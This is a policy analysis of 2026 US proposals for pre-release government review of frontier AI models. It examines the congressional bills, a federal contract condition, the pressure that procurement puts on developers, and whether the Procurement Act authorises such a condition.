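The FRONTIER Act is the oldest of the three bills. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it with four co-sponsors in July. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reported that the bill would let a new Commerce official license independent organisations to assess developers. The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a company's AI development if its actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", and companies that did not comply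 could face civil or criminal penalties. Sexton found that this version required auditors to report an imminent catastrophic risk within 72 hours but did not require anyone to decide before each release whether to block the model. Trahan has since revised the bill. Hashim and colleagues call the new version the least prescriptive of the three, with no binding federal safety standards, and Obernolte had not formally joined it.

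Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act is the closest to Carson's greenlight. It would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, whether or not they had federal contracts. Independent organisations would do the testing, as in the FRONTIER Act.

The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft from two Democrats, Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, and one Republican, Celeste Maloy. Government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before internal or external use. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and the commerce secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would be liable for unintended actions that their models take against other people. CAISI could also limit how fast companies' models gain capabilities and require a certain level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think these powers would in effect let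 CAISI ban fully automated AI research.

In a commentary on OpenAI's plan, Khan gives a reason to prefer government testers. Private assessors are useful when there are too many products for officials to examine, but there are only about five frontier developers. The government could probably start sooner by doing the work itself, and its testers would not depend on the companies for income. Because the workload may grow, Americans for Responsible Innovation would let accredited private firms help with examinations later, once the regulator had certified that enough of them were capable.

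| Proposal | Who tests | Who can block a release | Penalty or other consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexton's plan for Third Way | CAISI or licensed private auditors | The reviewing body | A model that fails stays off the market |
| OpenAI's June blueprint | CAISI | Nobody | Unspecified sanctions for breaking safety or reporting duties, and liability for severe harm |
| August blueprint from Americans for Responsible Innovation | Government examiners, perhaps with private firms later | Senior officials in an emergency, with court review | Penalties under the statute |
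| Amodei's November proposal | Independent testers | The government | A blocked release |
| FRONTIER Act | Independent organisations | The Commerce Department | Civil or criminal penalties in the July version |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | The Commerce Department's new regulator | No release without approval |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators | The commerce secretary | A blocked release, and liability for harm to others |

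All of these except OpenAI's plan would let the government stop a release directly, which Carson's contract condition could not do. They would also apply to a developer that sells nothing to the government.

### How long Congress might take

But none of these proposals is law. *AI Legislative Status*, a summer review by the lobbying team at the law firm Buchanan, reports that the only AI bill this Congress had passed by then was one against sharing deepfakes and "revenge porn". The Senate Commerce Committee had just postponed work on a package of AI bills until September because its members could not agree. Even Amodei, who wants a law, wrote in June that legislation "moves very slowly", as quoted in Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

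The House got a little further. Obernolte and Trahan released a 269-page draft on June 4, but they split it up because a single bill would have gone to as many as eight committees. Eleven of the resulting bills cleared the House Science Committee in July, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Obernolte called it "a frustratingly slow process". He hoped that the FRONTIER Act, which was before a different committee, would get a hearing in November, and that a combined bill might be ready for a vote in December.

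*Congress moves at tech pace* was more optimistic in July, because the FRONTIER Act had gone from discussion draft to introduced bill in only seven weeks. But passing a bill is harder than introducing one, and members will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed before a new Congress takes office in January 2027.

A law would not put a review in place immediately either. Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect after 18 months, so even if Trump signed it in January 2027, developers would not face most of its requirements until the middle of 2028, though the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders much sooner. Settling the details can also take years. Khan gives the example of a law on reporting cyberattacks that Congress passed in 2022. Four years later, the government still had not settled which incidents companies must report.

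A contract condition would probably be quicker than a law, though the GSA's experience suggests that Carson was optimistic to call it "immediately enforceable". But it needs a president who wants it, so Carson's plan depended on persuading Trump. Trump left the condition out of his June order, and in September he called the idea that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax", WLRN reported. He could also veto a bill, but Congress can draft and debate one without his support and can override a veto with a two-thirds vote in each house.

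## How much pressure federal contracts put on developers

If a president adopted Carson's condition, each developer would weigh the federal business it could lose against the cost of the review. Anthropic, one leading developer, says direct sales to governments make up less than 1% of its revenue. The condition would put much more pressure on developers if it also affected what they can sell to private companies that hold federal contracts, and that depends on how officials write it.

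### From a preference to a requirement

Three weeks after Trump signed the voluntary order, Tillipman (2026) argued in *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer* that government purchasing could make the review compulsory in practice. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but agencies can be selective about their suppliers without a licensing power. She described three ways a preference could become a requirement.

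The most direct way to set a purchasing standard is for Congress to write it into law. It did this in Section 508 of the Rehabilitation Act, which requires agencies to buy technology that people with disabilities can use.

The president can also set contract conditions through executive rules. He signs an order, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) tells agencies how to carry it out, and officials then amend the Federal Acquisition Regulation or issue interim instructions. Trump's order against "woke AI" followed this process. After OMB's guidance, the Department of Energy told its contracting officers to add a clause on unbiased AI to contracts. The department treats compliance as "material" to winning an award and getting paid, and it can end a contract over a violation. Carson's condition would follow the same process, if the president has the authority to impose it.

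The last route needs no general rule. A single agency can ask about the review when it invites bids, or a contracting officer can consider it when judging whether a company is responsible enough to do the work. Outsiders would find this hard to track, because the requirement would be scattered across thousands of separate purchases.

On any of these routes, an agency can use the review as a pass/fail minimum or as a scoring advantage. Suppose two companies bid to supply a chatbot. Company A's product scores 84 points out of 100 and Company B's scores 80, but only B's model has been through the review. With a pass/fail minimum, A cannot compete. With a scoring advantage of 10 points, B wins 90 to 84, but A could still have won with a product that scored 91.

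Carson asked for a minimum requirement. Tillipman thinks a scoring advantage is often more powerful at first, because companies change their behaviour before anyone announces a mandate, and an agency can turn the advantage into a requirement later. That seems right when rival products are similar, as many chatbots are. A scoring advantage would matter less to a developer whose model could do something no other model could.

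Agencies have reasons to want a central review. Few of them can test a frontier model's hacking capabilities, and no official wants to have chosen a model that later causes a major cyber incident. In March 2026 CAISI agreed to help the GSA evaluate models for USAi, the platform on which agencies try out AI systems. A developer that had completed a government review could show the result to every agency it hoped to sell to. Under Trump's order, though, "covered" status means only that a model is capable enough to need special handling. A cautious buyer might see that as a reason to avoid the model, whereas a greenlight would be a much clearer recommendation.

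### How a requirement reaches the developer

On July 8, 2026, the Federal Communications Commission ordered a $1 pilot of Anthropic's Claude from Carahsoft, a technology reseller in Virginia, rather than from Anthropic. The order ran for 85 days, according to Poulson (2026) in *U.S. Government publicly reactivates pilot for Anthropic's Claude*.

If the FCC had added Carson's condition to this order, Carahsoft would have had to promise that the model came from a developer with clearance. A reseller can't check that itself, so Carahsoft would have asked Anthropic for proof and written the same promise into its agreement with Anthropic. If Anthropic had lacked clearance, Carahsoft could not have filled the order, and the FCC would have had to pick another model. If Carahsoft had knowingly made a false promise, it could have been sued under the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover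 up to three times its losses from contractors that cheat it.

This liability gives contractors a reason to pass requirements on to their suppliers even when their contracts do not oblige them to. Some contracts do, such as those with the Energy Department's clause on unbiased AI, which applies to subcontractors at every level.

A developer may also supply the government through another company. The military, for example, has used Claude through Maven Smart System, a targeting platform made by the software company Palantir. Tillipman pointed out in March that a developer in that position may depend on a commercial agreement with the platform's owner, which gives it different rights and less leverage than a direct government contract would.

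Officials could word the condition narrowly or broadly for a company like Palantir. A narrow clause would stop Palantir from supplying an uncleared developer's model to the government, so it would have to replace the model in Maven. A broad clause would stop Palantir from using that developer's products anywhere in its business, including its work for private customers. The broad clause would cost the developer far more. Carson mentioned neither resellers nor subcontractors in his letter, so he left open the choice that would most affect how much pressure the condition puts on developers.

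Contractors already had reason to prepare for such clauses after NSPM-11, Trump's June memorandum on AI for national security. *Harden It or Ship It?* (2026), by the law firm Ward & Berry, advised them to check the developers whose models they rely on and to secure the right to pass new terms on to those developers before they needed it.

### Four earlier requirements

The government has used its purchasing to change how technology companies behave several times before, with mixed results.

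| Requirement | Origin | Later history | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accessible technology (Section 508) | Congress strengthened the law in 1998 | Enforceable standards from 2001 | Companies built accessibility into their ordinary products |
| Cloud security approval (FedRAMP) | OMB memorandum in 2011 | Congress wrote it into law in 2022 | Approval became a practical requirement for selling cloud services to agencies |
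| Defence cybersecurity certification (CMMC) | A 2010 order on sensitive information; the Pentagon announced the certification in 2019 | Phased into contracts from November 2025 | Contractors got it narrowed and delayed |
| Software-security attestation | Executive order in 2021 and OMB memorandum in 2022 | Standard form in 2024 | OMB withdrew the general requirement in January 2026 |

Section 508 is Carson's best precedent. Companies that wanted federal business had to document how accessible their products were, and other large customers began asking for the same documents. Tillipman explains that making one accessible product was cheaper than maintaining separate versions for the government and everyone else. The government therefore changed the commercial market without regulating it.

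The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) saves each agency from repeating the same security checks on a cloud service. It shows how guidance can become a requirement, but a company can meet that requirement with a special government edition of its product. The FCC's $1 order, for example, was for a version of Claude that met FedRAMP's standards. A government edition would not satisfy Carson's condition, which applies to the model a developer releases to the public.

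The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) protects sensitive government information on contractors' networks. The Pentagon took about six years to get from announcing the programme to putting it into contracts, partly because the industry fought over the terms. Defence contractors seldom give up Pentagon work, but they lobby and sue. AI developers would probably do the same, and with more leverage, because most of them depend far less on federal sales.

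The software security attestation is the closest precedent in form. President Biden ordered better software security after a series of serious hacks, and OMB told agencies to use only software whose maker had signed a statement that it followed secure development practices. The statement covered how the company worked as well as what it delivered. In January 2026 OMB dropped the requirement, saying it had put paperwork ahead of real security, and let each agency decide whether to keep using the form.

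Tillipman writes that federal risk frameworks "outlast the administrations that create them". That is true of FedRAMP and CMMC, but the attestation ended little more than three years after OMB's first memorandum, about a year into the next presidency. A developer that disliked Carson's condition might reasonably comply as little as possible and wait for the next president.

All four requirements were also more obviously connected to the government's interests as a buyer, since agencies wanted usable products, safe networks and secure software. None of them required a company to get government permission before selling a product to the public, so they are better evidence of how a requirement spreads than of whether companies would accept the proposed safety review.

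### What the government spends on AI

The US government spends very little of its contract money on AI. Agencies committed a record $808 billion to unclassified contracts in the 2025 fiscal year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Defense Contracts’ 9% Rise in FY25 Fueled New Government Record* (2026). Deltek's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Spending Trends, FY 2022-2024* found $5.6 billion in AI contracts over three years, or less than $2 billion a year.

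Most of that money does not go directly to the companies that train frontier models. IBM's *Federal AI Spending in 2026* reports that established firms such as Palantir, Booz Allen Hamilton and MITRE hold the largest shares of contract value, and that defence spending far exceeds everything else. Some of these firms buy models from developers, but contract records do not show how much of the money they pass on.

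The best-known awards to developers are the agreements that the Pentagon's AI office (CDAO) made with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI in July 2025. Each allows the Pentagon to spend up to $200 million (CDAO, 2025), though it may spend much less. In May 2026, the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies, including SpaceX, OpenAI and Google, for AI on its classified networks, according to Deltek's *The Latest Federal AI Developments Impacting Contractors* (2026).

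Civilian agencies have paid almost nothing for the AI products that developers offered in 2025 through the GSA's OneGov programme. Anthropic made Claude available to all three branches of government for $1 that August, according to ExecutiveGov's *GSA, Anthropic Expand OneGov Claude Agreement* (2026). OpenAI charged each agency $1, and Google charged $0.47. By May 2026 agencies had placed more than 120 orders under OneGov's AI offers, making the products available to about 3.4 million people, according to the official quoted in FedScoop's *GSA official on OneGov AI deals*, who also warned that prices would "eventually increase".

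FedScoop's *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028* reports that agencies now pay half price for the ChatGPT services they use, with no minimum. Anthropic switched to a 40% discount in October. It estimated that the deal could save federal, state and local governments $1 billion, according to Business Today's *Despite Pentagon blacklist, Anthropic expands US government AI deal* (2026). If that sum is 40% of the normal price, governments would still pay about $1.5 billion. That amount may cover several years, but it suggests that government business could become worth much more than when Carson wrote his letter.

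The $1 offers also show that developers valued federal customers for more than the immediate revenue. They may have hoped to win bigger contracts later, or to reassure private customers by having a government one. Losing the government would therefore matter more to a developer than its present federal sales suggest, although nobody outside the companies can say how much more.

### The federal share of developers' revenue

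Anthropic earned $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). In its IPO prospectus, the company put government contracts at less than 1% of annual revenue, Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business* reports. One percent of the nine-month figure is $332 million. By October 31 Anthropic was earning at a rate of $81 billion a year, according to Prothom Alo's *Anthropic valued at $1.5 trillion as IPO raises record $81 billion*, and 1% of that is $810 million.

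The federal part must be even smaller, because Anthropic also sells to state governments and to foreign governments such as Australia's. But it is unclear whether the company counts agencies' use of its models through Palantir, resellers or cloud providers. The figure also reflects a year in which the president had told agencies to stop using Anthropic's products.

OpenAI has not published a comparable share. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) reports its third-quarter revenue as $10 billion, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) puts its annualized revenue at about $50 billion at the end of November. OpenAI and Anthropic count revenue differently, so their figures are not precisely comparable. Even if the Pentagon spent its whole $200 million ceiling in one year, that would be 0.4% of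 OpenAI's annualized revenue. Civilian agencies were paying $1 each until the end of September.

Direct federal sales probably bring in less than 1% of revenue at both Anthropic and OpenAI. This estimate is well supported for Anthropic but closer to a guess for OpenAI. Many of the Pentagon's AI deals are "other transaction" agreements, which the government does not have to list on its public spending website. Poulson gives the example of a $3.5 million OpenAI contract with US Cyber Command. Much larger deals could also be missing from the site, but OpenAI would need about $500 million a year in federal sales to reach 1%.

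xAI is different because it belongs to SpaceX. The government is SpaceX's largest customer and paid it about $4 billion in 2025, according to Hindustan Times' *How SpaceX Became Embedded in America’s War Machine*. Most of this business is in rockets and satellites. Carson would add affiliates together to decide whether a developer faces review, but he did not say whether an affiliate would lose its contracts too. If it would, releasing a chatbot without clearance could cost SpaceX its launch business.

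The government seems unlikely to withhold contracts from developers that fail the review. SpaceX has the most federal money to lose, but it is also the company that the government would find hardest to drop. After Elon Musk fell out with Trump in 2025, White House officials looked at SpaceX's military contracts and concluded that they could not cancel them.

### Anthropic's exclusion in 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Trump told every agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk, a finding that can exclude a supplier from federal work. The legal dispute continues, but Anthropic's financial results are the best available evidence of how losing federal business affects a frontier developer.

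Anthropic's finance chief, Krishna Rao, told a court in March that hundreds of millions of dollars in 2026 revenue from work for the Defense Department alone were at risk. He thought the government's actions could cost the company "multiple billions" across its whole business, according to The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation*. Most of the danger came from other customers, who might read the government's order as broadly as possible and stop buying from Anthropic to be safe.

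Anthropic's revenue grew anyway, from an annual rate of $9 billion at the end of 2025. The rate was above $19 billion by early March, according to Small's *Anthropic More Than Doubled Its Revenue to Nearly $20 Billion* (2026), and passed $30 billion in April, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic's run-rate revenue skyrockets past USD 30 billion mark* (2026). By the end of October it had reached $81 billion. Rao had also warned that investors might lose confidence, but their valuation of the company rose from $380 billion shortly before the dispute to $965 billion in May.

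This does not prove that Rao was wrong, since Anthropic might have grown even faster without the dispute. The dispute also brought it some customers, as a boycott of OpenAI over its own Pentagon deal helped push Claude to the top of Apple's App Store. The full exclusion was also short. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026) reports that a California judge had blocked the government-wide ban by April 8, when an appeals court left the Pentagon's label in place. Anthropic regained its formal status as a federal contractor on June 12. The evidence therefore covers only a few months of partial exclusion during an extraordinary boom, and a permanent bar in a weaker market could do much more harm.

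Anthropic kept its two restrictions and sued. The dispute over military use was still unresolved in late October, when the GSA agreed to the new discount, but some agencies had returned to Anthropic months earlier. The FCC cancelled its first Claude pilot in March, 16 days after starting it, and ordered another in July. By June the National Security Agency was reportedly using Mythos with help from Anthropic's engineers.

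The military had never really stopped using Claude. Trump gave the Pentagon six months to phase it out, and commanders reportedly depended on it so heavily during the war with Iran that officials were prepared to use government powers to keep it. A threat to stop buying is weak when the buyer needs the product, and Carson's condition would apply to the companies whose products are hardest to replace.

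Developers might comply with the condition, for two reasons. First, Anthropic was defending limits that it considered a matter of principle, whereas it already takes part in safety reviews and has asked Congress to require them. A company that will not give up its principles for federal money might still accept a 30-day wait for it. Second, the other developers saw what happened to Anthropic. Tillipman thinks they quickly supported Trump's voluntary order partly to stay on good terms with such a powerful customer. This is plausible, but they had other reasons, including the hope of avoiding a mandatory order.

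Anthropic warned investors in October that the dispute could lead customers to delay or cancel purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). But a contract condition puts less than 1% of the company's revenue directly at risk, whereas an export directive like the one in June can stop all sales of a model.

### When a developer would give up the contracts

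An invented company, Alder AI, shows how the decision might work. Alder makes $200 million a year in profit from federal agencies and another $200 million from private contractors that would have to leave if Alder lost its clearance. Its new model should earn $250 million in profit a month, so a 30-day review would cost it $250 million.

Alder thinks there is a 10% chance of refusal. If that happened, it would release the model anyway and lose the $400 million. It would also lose $300 million from other customers, who would be nervous about a model the government had refused to clear. Alder should submit to the review if

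(1 − *p*) × (*F* + *C*) > *D* + *p* × *H*

where *p* is the chance of refusal, *F* is the profit from agencies, *C* is the profit from contractors that need a cleared model, *D* is the cost of the delay and *H* is the extra harm from a refusal. The left side is what Alder can expect to keep by taking part, and the right side is what taking part can be expected to cost.

With these numbers, Alder expects to keep $360 million at a cost of $280 million, so it submits. Small changes reverse the decision.

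| Invented case | Expected profit kept | Expected cost | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | $360 million | $280 million | Submit |
| Contractors may keep using uncleared models | $180 million | $280 million | Give up the contracts |
| 30% chance of refusal | $280 million | $340 million | Give up the contracts |
| Contractors may keep using uncleared models, but the review adds only 10 days | $180 million | $113 million | Submit |

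In the original case, Alder would give up its contracts once the chance of refusal passed about 21%. It would also give them up if it had to delay two such models in the same year, even if it were certain to get both clearances, because the delays would cost $500 million, more than the $400 million it was protecting. Developers release new models often, so requiring a separate clearance for each one could become too expensive even when each review is fairly short.

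The example leaves out some factors that would favour taking part. Alder might be able to fix the model after a refusal and try again. The reviewers might find a flaw that would have cost Alder far more after release. Alder could also spend the 30 days on tests it had already planned, which is why the last case assumes a shorter delay.

Real developers may have even more at stake in a delay. Anthropic's annual rate of revenue rose by $10 billion in October. Three days of growth at that pace adds about $1 billion to the following year's revenue, which is more than the company could have been earning from all its government contracts. A late release would not have stopped all of this growth, since much of it came from models already on sale, but a delay of a few days can still matter more to a fast-growing developer than its whole federal business.

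The largest developers accepted a 30-day review in August 2026, although no contract required it. They evidently thought they could tolerate the delay, at least while they remained free to end it. A developer facing Carson's open-ended review might value a firm 30-day limit more than any contract the government could offer.

### Developers the condition cannot reach

Foreign developers that publish their models' weights are the hardest to influence, because even a requirement passed down through contractors would not reach them. A contractor that had downloaded a DeepSeek model, for example, would have no agreement with DeepSeek to which it could add the requirement. If an agency told the contractor to use only cleared models, it could stop using DeepSeek's, but DeepSeek would lose little because the contractor had paid it nothing.

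The government can still keep such models out of its own work. Ward & Berry note that NSPM-11's rule against unapproved changes is hard to satisfy with models designed to be modified and passed on. Such a rule protects agencies but does not affect whether the developer publishes the model or who else downloads it.

The condition might also make foreign models more attractive to customers other than the government. In August, Democratic senators warned in the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (Senator Schiff's office, 2026) that sudden restrictions could lead customers to switch to Chinese models. The warning was not about contract terms, but a slow or unpredictable clearance process could have a similar effect on private customers, who would remain free to choose a model that no American official had reviewed.

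## Whether a president can impose the condition without Congress

No statute gives the president a general power to review AI models before their release. *Scaling Laws, Rapid Response* (Rozenshtein, Frazier and Ball, 2026), a podcast released three days before Carson's letter, discusses why the executive branch lacks clear authority for mandatory vetting. But Congress has given the president wide control over how agencies buy, so a president could probably require a safety review of the models they purchase. It would be much harder to defend a rule that a supplier needs a greenlight for everything it releases, which is the more natural reading of Carson's letter.

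### The Procurement Act

A president would rely mainly on the Federal Property and Administrative Services Act of 1949, which lawyers usually call the Procurement Act. Wiley quotes the two passages that matter most in *Navigating a New Judicial Landscape*. The law's purpose, stated in section 101 of title 40 of the US Code, is to give the government "an economical and efficient system" for buying and related work. Section 121(a) lets the president issue "policies and directives that the President considers necessary" to carry out the law, as long as they are consistent with it.

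The leading case is *AFL-CIO v. Kahn* (1979). President Carter was trying to slow inflation with voluntary limits on wages and prices. He ordered agencies to refuse contracts worth more than $5 million to companies that would not certify that they were following the limits. The AFL-CIO, a union federation, sued, and the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the order.

The judges asked whether the order had a "sufficiently close nexus" to economy and efficiency in purchasing, a test quoted in The Government Contractor's *How Presidential Power Over Procurement Can Be a Vehicle for Social Change* (2022). They found that it did, because companies that held down their prices would charge the government less. An agency might sometimes pay more because the lowest bidder had refused to comply, but the judges accepted Carter's view that savings elsewhere would outweigh the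 extra cost.

*Kahn* is the best precedent for Carson's proposal. Carter also made a voluntary standard a condition of federal business, and his limits covered a company's pay and prices generally, not just on government work. But the government benefited as a buyer much more directly than it would from a rule about releasing AI models. The judges also warned that their ruling did not give the president unlimited power.

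For decades the government read the decision broadly. In an older opinion, the Department of Justice wrote that every court to consider the question had found the president's authority to be broad. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Authority to Impose Requirements on Federal Contractors*, even an "attenuated link" to economy and efficiency may be enough to justify an order, although courts have found that some orders exceeded the president's authority.

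In *Chamber of Commerce v. Reich* (1996), the D.C. Circuit struck down President Clinton's 1995 order against contracting with companies that permanently replaced striking workers, because federal labour law allowed employers to hire permanent replacements. The judges thought Clinton was regulating labour relations, not just acting as a customer. No federal statute protects a developer's choice to release a model in the same way, so *Reich* would not decide a case about Carson's condition. But it does show that a president cannot turn a rule into a purchasing decision just by putting it in a contract.

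### Vaccines, wages and diversity programmes

Courts became more sceptical after President Biden required contractors to follow Covid-19 safety rules in 2021. *State of Georgia v. President of the United States* (2022) describes the disputed part of these rules, which required vaccination for employees who worked on or in connection with a covered contract and for people who shared a workplace with them.

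The Eleventh Circuit, which covers Georgia, Florida and Alabama, read the Procurement Act narrowly. Under its reading, the president can direct officials as they carry out the act's specific provisions, but the act's statement of purpose gives him no further power, according to Morrison Foerster's *Eleventh Circuit Narrows Scope of Nationwide Preliminary Injunction of Contractor Vax Mandate*. The judges did not think Congress had let a president tell agencies to "base every procurement decision on the health of the contracting workforce", as quoted in JD Supra's *The Contractor Vaccine Mandate Is Back*. Agencies' ordinary authority to set contract terms was not enough to support the vaccine mandate either, according to Schwabe's *Eleventh Circuit Declares Federal Contractor COVID-19 Mandate Beyond President’s Authority*.

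A developer could make almost the same argument against Carson's condition. If a president may not base every purchase on whether a supplier's staff are vaccinated, he arguably may not base every AI purchase on what a supplier sells to other people. The government would answer that vaccination was a medical decision for millions of workers, whereas the review would apply to a few companies and to the kind of product agencies buy.

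The appeals courts also disagreed about Biden's $15 minimum wage for people working on federal contracts. The Ninth Circuit's *State of Nebraska v. Su* (2024) rejected the wage rule, holding that the purpose clause alone does not authorise one. Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, pointed out that this directly contradicted the Tenth Circuit. The Fifth Circuit then sided with Biden, describing the power as "proprietary, as opposed to regulatory, authority", according to Inside Government Contracts' *Fifth Circuit Adds New Wrinkle to Ongoing Fight* (2025). Less than two months later, the court vacated its opinion and the lower court's judgment because Trump had repealed the wage order and there was nothing left to decide, according to the case history in U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Texas v. Biden*.

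| Court and year | Contract condition | Ruling | Later history |
|---|---|---|---|
| D.C. Circuit, 1979 | Wage and price limits | For the president | The Supreme Court declined to hear the case |
| Eleventh Circuit, 2022 | Vaccination | Against, but only the plaintiffs kept their protection | The mandate expired in May 2023 |
| Fifth Circuit, 2022 | Vaccination | Against | The mandate expired in May 2023 |
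| Sixth Circuit, 2023 | Vaccination | Against | The mandate expired in May 2023 |
| Ninth Circuit, 2023 | Vaccination | For the president | The court vacated the ruling as moot |
| Tenth Circuit, 2024 | Minimum wage | For the president | Trump repealed the wage order in March 2025 |
| Ninth Circuit, 2024 | Minimum wage | Against | Trump repealed the wage order in March 2025 |
| Fifth Circuit, 2025 | Minimum wage | For the president | The court vacated the ruling as moot |
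| Fourth Circuit, 2026 | Certification about diversity programmes | For the president at an early stage | The case returned to the trial court |

The Supreme Court has not settled the disagreement. Bloomberg Law's *Vax Mandate Orders Muddy President’s Procurement Act Authority* (2023) reported that the end of the vaccine mandate made a Supreme Court ruling very unlikely, and the repeal of the wage order removed another opportunity for one. While Biden was still president, The Regulatory Review's *A Fresh Look at the President’s Procurement Power* argued that most appeals courts still read the law broadly and that the vaccine rulings were partly a reaction to how sweeping the mandate was. That is a fair explanation of some of the rulings, but not of the Ninth Circuit's wage decision, because wages are a much more ordinary subject for a contract.

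The result could therefore depend on where a developer sued. Anthropic and OpenAI are based in San Francisco, in the Ninth Circuit, where the wage ruling would help them. The government would rather defend the condition in Washington, where *Kahn* is the precedent. A win for one developer, such as Anthropic, might not free others, such as Google, from the condition. Justia's *State of Georgia v. President of the United States* (2022) explains that the Eleventh Circuit thought a nationwide injunction was too broad and protected only the parties that had sued.

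A developer would probably also invoke the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect Congress to clearly authorize a new power of great economic and political importance before the executive claims it. According to the Constitutional Accountability Center, which had filed a brief supporting Biden, the Ninth Circuit found no violation in the wage case because the rule was not a "transformative" expansion of the president's authority. Presidents had set pay conditions for contractors before, but none has required companies to get approval before selling software to the public. This argument would therefore be stronger against Carson's condition than it was against the minimum wage.

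Trump's order on diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) requires contractors to certify that they do not run DEI programmes that break federal discrimination law. The challengers relied on the First and Fifth Amendments rather than on the limits of the Procurement Act, according to Pillsbury's *Fourth Circuit Anti-DEI Executive Orders Likely Not Facially Unconstitutional*. A Maryland judge blocked the certification in February 2025. The Fourth Circuit suspended that injunction three weeks later and vacated it on February 6, 2026, according to Segal (2026), in *What 4th Circ.-Approved DEI Ban Means for Employers*.

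Three days after the ruling, the U.S. Department of Justice (2026) brought it to the Ninth Circuit's attention in a case that the San Francisco AIDS Foundation had filed against another part of the DEI orders. But the Fourth Circuit had considered only whether the wording was unconstitutional on its face. Patterson Belknap notes that a company can still object to how officials apply the orders to it, and that a trial judge in Washington had reasoned in much the same way in 2025. Tillipman reported in June that a more specific contract clause issued in 2026 had also led to litigation.

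This gives Carson only limited support. The certification covers programmes that "violate any applicable" discrimination law, according to JD Supra's *Fourth Circuit’s Narrow Ruling on Anti-DEI Executive Orders*, so as written, a contractor promises only to obey existing law. Carson's condition would require a developer to have its models tested before release, which no law now requires.

### The model an agency buys and the models a company releases

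The easiest condition to defend is one that concerns the product in the contract, such as a test of whether an outsider could use an agency's chatbot to get into the agency's network. Even a judge who reads the Procurement Act narrowly could accept such a test, because agencies already have the power to specify what they need.

Congress has also limited how restrictive those specifications can be. The Competition in Contracting Act of 1984 requires agencies to seek "full and open competition", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Noncompetitive Federal Contract Awards* (2026). Agencies may include restrictive terms only to the extent that they need them or another law authorises them. An agency can easily explain why it needs a tested model, but would have more trouble explaining why it needs the supplier to have permission to sell a different model to somebody else.

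Carson's wording makes that explanation harder, because his greenlight is for a public release, not for use by an agency, and his condition could cover every contract a developer holds. A court would judge a president's order on its own text and reasons, not on Carson's letter. But if the order repeated his description of the condition as a means of enforcement, a developer could cite that description as evidence that the president was regulating the industry.

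Officials could write the condition in several ways, with quite different chances in court.

| Invented contract clause | Best argument for it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| "The model in this contract has completed CAISI's evaluation." | The agency is inspecting what it buys | It may exclude suppliers that the agency could have used |
| "The model in this contract has a greenlight for public release." | The public version and the agency's version share the same flaws | A model may be unsafe for the public but useful under federal control |
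| "The developer has a greenlight for every model it releases." | Dangerous releases raise the cost of defending federal networks | The government is regulating private sales |
| "The contractor uses no uncleared models anywhere in its business." | A contractor's own systems may hold federal data | It covers work that has nothing to do with the contract |

The third clause is closest to what Carson wanted, and its best defence comes from *Kahn*. Carter argued that lower inflation would save the government money. A president could likewise argue that having fewer dangerous models in public hands would reduce attacks on federal computers and so lower agencies' costs. But if a developer gave up its contracts to release its model, the government would face the attacks and also lose a supplier. Carter's condition at least gave agencies lower prices from every company that signed.

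The Pentagon accounts for most federal AI spending. Much of its purchasing rests on a separate statute which, according to The Government Contractor, has no language like the Procurement Act's about an economical and efficient system. Presidents have nevertheless cited only the Procurement Act in orders that covered both civilian and defence contracts. An order on frontier models should probably explain separately why the Pentagon needs the review.

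### The disclaimer in Executive Order 14409

Because of Trump's disclaimer about licensing, officials cannot cite the voluntary framework as authority for requiring a licence. An agency that required the NSA's approval before any developer released a covered model would need some other law to authorize this.

But the disclaimer applies only to section 3, and it withholds authorisation without forbidding anything. An agency could still use its ordinary contracting powers to ask about the review when making a purchase.

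*Kahn* raised a similar problem. The law behind Carter's wage and price limits let his officials set only voluntary standards, and Congress had said that the law did not authorise mandatory controls. The unions argued that the threat to withhold contracts made the standards mandatory. The court disagreed, because nobody has a right to a government contract and a company that disliked the terms could do business elsewhere. By that reasoning, Carson's condition would not be a "mandatory" requirement.

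A developer could reply that this is unrealistic if the condition spreads through contractors to much of its private business. But the developer could not sue to enforce the disclaimer, and Trump or a later president could replace the order at any time. The disclaimer is mainly useful as evidence of what Trump intended in June. A president who wanted Carson's condition would be wise to issue a new order that gives reasons connected to purchasing.

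### Reporting under the Defense Production Act

Carson also wanted developers to report on dangerous capabilities under Title VII of the Defense Production Act. The Congressional Research Service's *Evaluating the Defense Production Act* describes a power in that title to obtain information on the industrial base, the companies and factories that national defence depends on. The president can demand reports, inspect records and property, and take sworn testimony. Anyone who wilfully refuses faces a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison.

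Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required reports from companies that were training, or planning to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. The threshold was 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report them.

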